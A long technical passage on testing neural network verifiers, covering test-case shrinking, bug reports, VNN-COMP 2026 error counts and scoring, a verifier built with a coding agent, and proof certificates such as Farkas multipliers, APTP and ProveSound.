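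The same idea would work for a network that DeepGalaxy has mutated 100 times. The tester would apply ddmin to the list of mutations and replay each shortened list on the original network and specification. If a single mutation causes the failure, this takes about 13 runs, or 9 minutes at DeepGalaxy's usual speed. The worst case is 10,300 runs, or nearly five days. For the replay to work, DeepGalaxy would have to save every random choice it makes, including the noise added to each weight.

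*WDD* (2024) improves ddmin for inputs whose parts differ greatly in size by accounting for those sizes when it divides the input. This could also help with networks, since one layer may have thousands of neurons and the next only ten.

### What to put in a bug report

A small test case doesn't replace the original. Hildebrandt and Zeller point out that a bug report should be as specific as possible, so that the developer can recreate the failure, while a test case should be as simple as possible. A useful report on a verifier therefore includes:

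- the network and specification files for both the original and the smaller case
- the verifier's version, full settings and random seed, along with the versions of its libraries and the processor or graphics card it ran on
- the verdict, and evidence that it is wrong, such as a counterexample at full precision with the network's output there
- the smallest known change that makes the failure disappear, such as turning off one setting or removing one neuron

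Troxell and colleagues told the developers exactly which conditions triggered the "or" bug, including the setting that had to be on, and proposed a fix. Under their fix, the verifier would return "violated" as soon as it found one alternative possible, and "holds" only after ruling out all of them. If it ruled out some but couldn't decide the rest, it would return "unknown". The developers quickly approved the change.

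A bug report should also make clear how serious the fault is, and a tester can sometimes show that a false alarm is worse than it looks. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes how his group does this with programs that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. When such a program wrongly rejects a correct design, its counterexample often contains the wrong value it computed. The group then has the program try to prove that the design produces that value, and the program sometimes succeeds in proving this false claim.

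The same trick could work on a neural network verifier. Suppose it returns "violated" for the running example, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), and gives y as −0.1 at x = 1.2, where the correct value is 0.8. The tester can narrow the region to that one point and run the verifier on the property y < 0. If it returns "holds", the fault that caused the false alarm can also make the verifier accept a false property.

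The small case remains useful after the developer fixes the bug. Donaldson's team at Google shrank graphics programs that had exposed driver bugs and added them to the official tests that new drivers must pass. A verifier's developers can do the same with a six-neuron network, which is quick enough to check after every code change.

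## How often verifiers have been wrong in competition

VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same test cases every year, so it is also a large differential test. Bunel and colleagues noted contradictions between verifiers as early as 2017, before the competition began. In 2021, the organisers attributed 14 mismatches to Debona, and in 2022 they counted 41 incorrect results from CGDTest. In 2023, the scoring missed Marabou's false proofs on the vision-transformer benchmark because nobody had a counterexample.

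Even for visible errors, the count depends on the scoring rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports two scorings, one with a numerical tolerance and one without, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between them. The 2026 contest was larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,373 test cases in the 24 benchmarks of its main track.

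### What the scoring rewards

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. If a verifier is unsure whether a property holds, and p is the chance that nobody will refute it, answering "holds" gains on average

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150 points.

The expected score is positive if p, the probability that the tool's answer is correct, is above 93.75%. Below that, the tool does better to answer "unknown", which scores 0. The organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and dropped the bonus for fast answers in 2025.

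The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A negative total counts as 0. One error for every 15 correct answers is therefore enough to reduce a tool's score on a benchmark to 0, and further errors don't lower it. On safeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers, Agate gave 162 correct answers and 661 incorrect ones. Eleven errors were enough to bring its score to 0, so the other 650 had no effect on it.

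The penalty for wrong answers can be severe, even for a strong tool. NeuralSAT decided 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP cases correctly, but its 86 errors reduced its score there from 89 to 0. Eight errors on SoundnessBench reduced its score by about another 51 points. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have finished with about 1,866 points instead of 1,725.5 and taken third place from PyRAT, which had 1,813.6.

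The penalty does not discourage false proofs on benchmarks where nobody finds a violation. A program that printed "holds" for every test case without reading it would score 100 on each of the four benchmarks, out of 24, where no tool found a valid counterexample. It would also score 73 on LinearizeNN, where only one of the 60 properties is false, and at or near 0 on each of the others. Its total of about 475 would beat SobolBox, which scored 450.8.

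### The 2026 errors

This table shows the errors that Ladner and colleagues list for the main track, including missing counterexamples. The share is a tool's number of errors divided by its total number of scored answers, correct and incorrect. The last column follows from the results for each benchmark, as explained below.

| Tool | Errors | Share of answers | Where | Most that can be false "holds" |
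|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 79% | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP | Not estimated |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 3.4% | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 | 4.0% | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 0.6% | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | 8 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0.4% | cGAN | 2 |
| CORA | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU | 1 |
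| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench | 1 |

The list has no errors for Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright or n2v. Excluding Agate, the tools made 180 errors in about 24,300 answers, or 0.7%. Two tools made 140 of those errors on safeNLP, whose networks have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. These networks are among the easiest in the contest, and two other tools decided all 1,080 cases without an error.

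Agate's total of 955 errors is weak evidence about its proofs because of the bug in its counterexample output. It got no credit for a violation on any benchmark. Up to 940 of the errors may be real violations with corrupted counterexamples. At least 15 must have another cause, because Agate had that many more errors on three benchmarks than there could be violations. Six of these were on cGAN, at least eight on a benchmark of power-grid networks, and one on nn4sys, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties.

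### False proofs or bad counterexamples?

The published totals combine false "holds" verdicts with invalid or missing counterexamples. Simple arithmetic can narrow down how many errors were of each kind, because a false "holds" can occur only on instances where the property is violated, while an invalid counterexample can occur on any instance.

The clearest example is ACT, which made three errors on ACAS Xu. Three tools decided all 186 cases and agreed that 139 properties hold and 47 are violated. ACT got credit for 46 of the violations, so it could have wrongly proved at most one property. At least two of its three errors must therefore be false alarms about properties that hold.

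On the distribution-shift benchmark, where networks distort a handwritten digit and then classify it, the best tools found that 64 properties hold and 8 are violated. ACT got credit for all 64 properties that hold but only one violation, so its seven errors are all on violated properties. It is unclear from the totals whether ACT returned "holds" for these or found the violations but supplied bad counterexamples.

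NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP are just as ambiguous. It missed 89 of the 662 violations and 28 of the 418 true properties, so between 58 and 86 of the errors are on violated properties.

The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which suggests that a change in the rules may explain some of these errors. Attacks often push inputs to the edge of the allowed region, where rounding can carry them slightly outside it, and the 2026 rules removed the tolerance for this. If this happened on safeNLP, a counterexample that passed within the tolerance in 2025 would have incurred a 150-point penalty in 2026. The organisers have published every tool's result files, so anyone can check this by looking up the verdicts and measuring how far the inputs fall outside the region.

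SuperSimple's 14 errors look more like false proofs. If a rounding or parsing fault produced its 31 suspicious "holds" verdicts on SAT ReLU, the same fault would also produce false "holds" verdicts on satisfiable formulas that the attack failed to solve. There were 16 such formulas, and SuperSimple may have declared 14 of them unsatisfiable, which would make 14 of its 45 "holds" verdicts on the benchmark wrong.

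SobolBox's two errors are probably also false "holds" answers. It answered all 21 cGAN cases and got credit for 10 of the 12 confirmed violations, so both errors are on the other two violations, which its sampling could easily have missed.

CORA and alpha-beta-CROWN each have one error, and both remain undecided. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU and found 49 of the 50 counterexamples, so its error is on the remaining satisfiable formula. Alpha-beta-CROWN's error is on SoundnessBench, which its own team contributed. It got credit for 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples there, and its error was on the one remaining case.

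Without Agate, the published totals are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 178 false "holds" verdicts. Testers would find separate counts of unsound proofs, invalid counterexamples and missing counterexamples much more useful.

### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, an optimisation solver and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,108 cases in the main track with no recorded errors, while nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, had 58 errors.

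A new program of this kind might be expected to contain many bugs. The best evidence about Vibecheck's record comes from comparing its 1,947 "holds" verdicts with alpha-beta-CROWN's. On 13 benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN decided every case, and Vibecheck got credit for 1,286 "holds" verdicts. Alpha-beta-CROWN must have proved all of those properties too, apart from possible near misses within the output tolerance, because Vibecheck would have lost points if alpha-beta-CROWN had found a valid counterexample.

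On the other benchmarks, the tools may have proved different properties, but some overlap is unavoidable. TinyImageNet has 200 properties, of which at least 39 are violated, so at most 161 can hold. Each tool proved 139, so at least 117 must be the same. Adding up the smallest possible overlaps across these benchmarks gives another 465 shared proofs. In total, alpha-beta-CROWN agreed with at least 1,751 of Vibecheck's "holds" verdicts, or 90%.

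This is good evidence that those verdicts are right, but weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound. Vibecheck tunes the slopes of its lines in the style of alpha-beta-CROWN, so the two tools share some mathematics. A coding agent may also have learned from the published code of earlier verifiers and could repeat their mistakes. A developer can also run the public benchmarks before the contest and fix every disagreement with known results. ACAS Xu, for example, still uses the ten properties its creators published in 2017.

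The benchmarks with known answers are harder to pass by imitation. Vibecheck got all 100 SAT ReLU cases right. On SoundnessBench, it found 39 counterexamples, more than any tool except alpha-beta-CROWN, and finished first because it made no errors. But its attacks may have found most of those counterexamples, so it would be worth running Vibecheck on both benchmarks with the attacks switched off, and on networks with planted counterexamples and less common layers.

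### Two hundred vision transformers

The vision-transformer benchmark that Marabou had "solved" in 2023 was still in use in 2026. This time, ACT returned "holds" for all 200 cases:

| Tool | "Holds" verdicts, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full points. Its verdicts matched those of alpha-beta-CROWN in 123 cases, so at most 77 had no support from any other tool.

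Failure to find a counterexample is especially weak evidence that a property holds on this benchmark. The alpha-beta-CROWN team built it from two small transformers and 100 images for each, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255. The team first removed all candidates for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and those that basic bound propagation could easily prove. The team warns in its description that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers, and refers readers to work by Zhou and colleagues.

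The same filter makes it plausible that all or nearly all 200 properties are true. ACT's verdicts could then be correct even if its proofs are faulty. They could also be correct because ACT computes better bounds for transformers, although its entry in the competition report describes no transformer-specific method.

ACT's other results give some reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, which uses residual image networks, it proved 35 properties while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. Given that gap on a more familiar architecture, it would be somewhat surprising if ACT could prove every property on a harder one. If its seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark were false "holds", ACT returned "holds" for 71 of the 72 cases there, which would resemble its result on the transformers.

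ACT has a built-in check that compares sampled runs with its computed bounds, but Ladner and colleagues don't say whether it was switched on for these cases. ACT also did not enter SoundnessBench, so the matter remains unresolved.

A tester could check ACT's verdicts without waiting for a stronger verifier. One test would be to run ACT, with its attacks off, on the transformers in the original SoundnessBench that exposed errors in Marabou, if ACT can read them. For each of the 200 competition cases, the tester could also raise the radius from 1/255 until an attack finds a counterexample. If ACT still returned "holds" at that larger radius, its proof would be wrong. If it stopped returning "holds" well before that point, its original verdicts would be more believable.

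The 200 verdicts also affected other tools' scores. Because ACT had the highest score on the benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 61.5 on it instead of 100. Removing ACT's verdicts would have left the final ranking unchanged, but ACT would have lost 100 of its 650 points.

### Errors that nobody could count

At least one tool produced a valid counterexample in about 1,180 of the 3,373 main-track cases, and more than half of those cases were from the safeNLP benchmark. In the remaining cases, roughly 2,190, it would have gone unnoticed if a tool had wrongly reported "holds".

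The check is weakest for the best tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, because it found 1,182 violations, nearly all of those that any tool found. The other tools therefore found almost no counterexamples that could show one of its proofs to be false. A tool that misses many violations leaves far more chances for others to expose a false proof, so its error count may be higher even if its proof code is no worse.

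A verifier can have a low error count without proving its verdicts. In 2026, SobolBox got credit for 204 "holds" verdicts, with at most two false ones counted against it, but none of its verdicts is based on a proof. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results don't distinguish "holds" verdicts reached this way from proven ones, and both earn 10 points.

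The organisers don't yet use the known answers that some benchmarks provide. If every tool had missed a counterexample planted in SoundnessBench, a false proof of the property it violates would have earned full points. Ladner and colleagues say future contests may use these answers as the ground truth and test soundness more rigorously.

The counts also apply to programs and settings that ordinary users may never run. Teams choose their tools' settings for the competition, and NNV selects its methods separately for each benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers keep their competition entry in a separate repository and tell users to install the main version for any other purpose. The entry's single error is therefore weak evidence of how often the main version is wrong with default settings on a new kind of network.

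Most of the networks are small, too. SafeNLP, which provides almost a third of the main-track cases, has about 4,000 parameters per network, and the vision transformers have about 70,000 each. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 cases. Nobody found a violation in any of those cases, so the error counts would not have included a false proof about that network.

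## Checking a proof instead of trusting the verifier

A verifier normally gives no checkable evidence for a "holds" verdict, but it could write out a proof, called a certificate, for a separate program to check. If the checker is correct and accepts the proof, the verdict can be trusted even if the verifier has bugs. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

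SAT and SMT solvers already produce proofs that can be checked without trusting the solver. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended this to neural networks by adding proof production to the verifier Marabou.

### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

No number x satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. This can be proved mechanically. Rewriting the second inequality as −x ≤ −0.5 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. Adding true inequalities always gives a true one, so the original two cannot both be true.

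Sometimes an inequality needs multiplying by a positive number first. In the running example, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), the verifier has to show that no x from 0.5 to 1.5 gives y ≤ 0. Let f be the output of the second hidden neuron. The first neuron is always on in this region, so y = x − 2f. If the second neuron is on too, then f = x − 1, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

x ≤ 1.5, x − 2f ≤ 0 and f − x ≤ −1.

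If we double the third inequality and add all three, x and f cancel on the left and 1.5 + 0 − 2 remains on the right. The result is again 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 2.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. For a system Av ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

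- Some v satisfies every inequality.
- Some list of non-negative multipliers λ gives λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

A verifier may need a linear-programming solver to find λ, but the checker only multiplies and adds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. With exact fractions, the result doesn't depend on a solver's numerical tolerance.

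If the property is false, no valid certificate exists. Changing the weight −2 to −3.1 turns the second inequality into x − 3.1f ≤ 0. The multipliers 2.1, 1 and 3.1 still cancel the variables, but they leave 0 ≤ 0.05, which is true. The invented verifier that omits the constant from its DeepPoly line "proves" this property using f ≤ 0.5(x − 1). A checker would reject that proof because the inequality doesn't follow from the network.

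Marabou uses a version of the lemma for equations whose variables each have a lower and an upper bound. In the running example, it would combine y = x − 2f and f = x − 1 into x + y − 2 = 0. Since x is at most 1.5 and y is at most 0, the left side is at most −0.5, so it can't be 0.

### One certificate for each case

Farkas' lemma covers only linear constraints, so the proof has to treat the on and off states of a ReLU separately. It forms a tree that follows the verifier's own case splits, with multipliers at the end of each branch. If the verifier splits on both neurons of the running example, the tree has three leaves:

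| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | x ≤ 0, −x ≤ −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| First on, second off | −x ≤ −0.5, x − 2f ≤ 0, f ≤ 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| Both on | x ≤ 1.5, x − 2f ≤ 0, f − x ≤ −1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

Isac and colleagues describe a checker that works through the tree like this:

1. It reads the original test case and confirms that the constraints at the root match it.
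2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both states of a ReLU in the network.
3. At each leaf, it collects the constraints along the path and confirms that the multipliers produce a contradiction.

The second step would catch a verifier that loses part of the problem after a split. Zhou and colleagues inserted a bug of this kind and often failed to detect it.

Verifiers also tighten the ranges of neurons, often thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of every change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them as the bounds change. Some deductions about ReLUs are not linear combinations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, so is the sum entering it. The proof records these deductions as lemmas, and the checker accepts only those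 that follow a fixed list of rules.

A proof of "holds" may still need a tree with exponentially many leaves. A method that always gave short proofs would show that NP = coNP, which is an open question.

### Marabou's proofs

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of the 180 cases. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average. Checking the proofs took either a third or two-thirds as long as solving, depending on how one reads the reported figure of 66.5%.

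The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per test case. The checker rejected 77 of them, roughly one in 19,000. A single rejected leaf makes a proof incomplete, so only 97 of the 113 proofs passed. Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It proved each one in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right despite the errors in some of its certificates.

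The overhead figure probably understates the full overhead, because Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. They left Marabou's preprocessing on, but it ran before proof production began, so the certificates don't cover preprocessing errors. The method also handles only piecewise-linear functions, so it doesn't apply to Marabou's false proofs on SoundnessBench, which involved Tanh and transformers.

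Later work made the proofs smaller and easier to check independently. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes facts that are unnecessary for the final contradictions. This cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but made verification take 7% to 20% longer. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, an SMT proof format that existing checkers can read. In this version, Marabou tests each list of multipliers before writing it and marks the leaf for an outside solver if the test fails.

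Marabou's original checker was C++ code inside Marabou, so it was not very independent. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe another checker, which they wrote in Imandra. Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so they could prove properties of the checker's own code. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest writing the same checking algorithm in several languages, since a precise checker may be slower than one built for speed.

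### A format for several verifiers

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) describes a proof format, APTP, that leaves out the multipliers and records only which neurons are on and off at each leaf. For the running example, a proof could list two cases, one with the second neuron on and one with it off. The checker writes the constraints for each case itself and uses Gurobi to determine whether they have a solution. It rejects the proof if any case has a solution.

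Proofs in this format are easy to produce because a verifier that splits on neurons already makes the decisions that the proof records. Duong and colleagues added the format to alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The checker doesn't use the verifier's bounds, so errors in those bounds don't affect it. On the example with the weight −3.1, the faulty verifier would produce a tree with a single leaf, and Gurobi would find the violation at x = 1.5.

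The experiments in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* covered 400 true properties of 16 fully connected and convolutional networks, with up to 1.7 million parameters. Each case had a combined limit of 1,000 seconds for verification, proof production and checking. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 cases, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of that gap may come from the verifiers, since Marabou completed only one convolutional case.

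A fairer comparison used 54 problems that Marabou had verified, with its proofs converted to the new format. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one. The mean times were 204 and 9 seconds. (The slides by Duong and colleagues label these figures as medians, but the columns must be swapped, because a median of 204 seconds is impossible with the stated mean of 4.)

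The checker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs across different settings of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves, each with about 600 neurons that could still be on or off, while alpha-beta-CROWN's averaged 230 leaves with about 410 such neurons each. Gurobi therefore still has to do a lot of searching at each leaf.

The main weakness of the approach is that the checker relies on the solver Gurobi, which calculates in floating point, and a mistake there could make the checker accept a false proof. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but that count excludes Gurobi. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the solver is correct and suggest using several solvers.

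Their checker also computes ranges for neurons to simplify the problems it sends to Gurobi. If an error in those ranges made the second neuron in the −3.1 example appear to be always off, the checker would replace y with x and accept the false property.

Duong and colleagues prove on paper that their algorithm is correct. They also ran CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, on a simplified version of about 100 lines. This version had no optimisations and used an artificial condition in place of Gurobi's answer. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it ran out of time, which gives some support to the basic loop but very little to the rest.

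### Proofs about a smaller network

Because a smaller network should have a smaller proof, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging neurons with similar ranges and replacing their effect with an interval. One part of the certificate then proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original.

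In the running example, suppose x goes only from 0.5 to 1.1. The second neuron's output is then between 0 and 0.1, so its contribution to y is between −0.2 and 0. Replacing the neuron with that interval gives y ≥ 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which proves the property without a split. The checker has to confirm the interval as well as the final bound.

On the full region, up to 1.5, the interval is −1 to 0, and the smaller network allows y = −0.5 at x = 0.5. The original network gives 0.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The algorithm then makes the smaller network more precise and tries again. It produces a proof only after a verifier has returned "holds", so it can use a fast verifier without proof support for the first attempt.

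Elboher and colleagues explain how to do this with Marabou's proofs and CORA's method for merging neurons. They call it work in progress and give no measurements, so the reduction in proof size is expected but not yet demonstrated.

### Proving the rules once

A verifier has to produce a new certificate for each verdict. ProveSound, a tool by Singh and colleagues, instead checks a verifier's bound-propagation rules once for all networks. It builds a symbolic network, with unknowns for the neurons' values and bounds, that represents every part of a network where a rule could apply. It then uses an SMT solver to search for values that make the rule wrong.

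For DeepPoly's upper line, the question is whether any l < 0 < u and any z between them satisfy

max(z, 0) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

No values of l, u and z put the ReLU's output above the line, so the line is sound for every ReLU that can switch in any network. Dropping the constant changes the right side to uz/(u − l). The solver can then return the counterexample l = −0.5, u = 0.5 and z = 0.5, where the ReLU outputs 0.5 but the line gives 0.25.

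Such a proof rules out mathematical errors, including a wrong slope, a lower bound used in place of an upper one, or a shortcut that is valid only for some networks. The specification language deliberately omits implementation details, so the proof doesn't rule out coding errors such as mistyping a correct formula, applying it to the wrong neurons, or reusing an old bound after a split. It also doesn't cover faults in the parser, the branching code or the underlying libraries. A certificate checker can catch many of these faults when they lead to a false verdict, because it doesn't depend on how the verifier reached its answer.

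### What users still have to trust

With certificates, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. They have good reason to trust a short checker that uses exact arithmetic and whose code has been proved correct. They have less reason to trust one that calls a large commercial solver, though it still catches many verifier bugs.

The checker also has to read the network and specification correctly. Suppose x goes from 0 to 2 in the running example and the parser reads y ≤ 0 as y < 0, which hides the violation at x = 2. The case with both neurons on then gives x ≤ 2, x − 2f < 0 and f − x ≤ −1. Multiplying these by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them gives 0 < 0. The contradiction is valid, but it follows from the misread specification. A checker with a separate parser might reveal the mismatch, but one that shares the verifier's parser would repeat the mistake. The ready-made parsers for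 VNN-LIB 2.0 reduce the number of misreadings but make it more likely that both programs share any that remain.

Even a correct parser doesn't ensure that the specification expresses what its author meant. If someone swaps the limits in the running example, the constraints become −x ≤ −1.5 and x ≤ 0.5. Adding them gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1, so the property has a valid two-line certificate. A checker should accept this certificate, although it provides no evidence about the network.

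A certificate usually doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed program or mistakes in converting the trained network to the verified file. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces the risk of conversion mistakes by defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its runtime executes the same graph that its certificates describe, so users don't have to trust an exported copy. They lose this benefit if they deploy a different version of the network.

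### Testing and proof

Testing has practical advantages over certificates. A tester can run any verifier, including the closed-source PyRAT, without asking its developers to change it. Most of the tests in the earlier sections need only ordinary hardware and some files. Testing also exposes faults that proofs of "holds" don't address, such as crashes, invalid counterexamples and parsing errors, and it works on networks that neither Marabou's certificates nor APTP can handle, such as transformers.

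No number of passed tests can prove a verifier sound. A verifier that wrongly returned "holds" for 1.4% of false properties would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 206 independent tests, the number of hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Showing with 95% confidence that this error rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At 100 seconds each, they would take more than nine years on one machine. Even then, the result would apply only to cases like those tested. If a verdict has a valid certificate, the verifier's general error rate doesn't matter for that verdict.

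Developers therefore need tests to find and fix bugs, while someone about to rely on a particular verdict should ask for a certificate if one can be produced for the network. The checker also needs testing, and properties with planted counterexamples work well for this. They have no valid proof, so any proof of them that the checker accepts exposes a bug. A tester can also delete a leaf that a proof needs and see whether the checker rejects the proof.

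Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP is to require solvers to produce proofs of "unsat". Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT already have versions that produce APTP proofs, but the checker can't yet read residual networks, which appear in several benchmarks. The vision transformers, for which ACT's 200 "holds" verdicts remain in doubt, would need a new kind of certificate. The organisers could start by asking for proofs on the benchmarks with plain ReLU networks, with a separate time limit for checking them.
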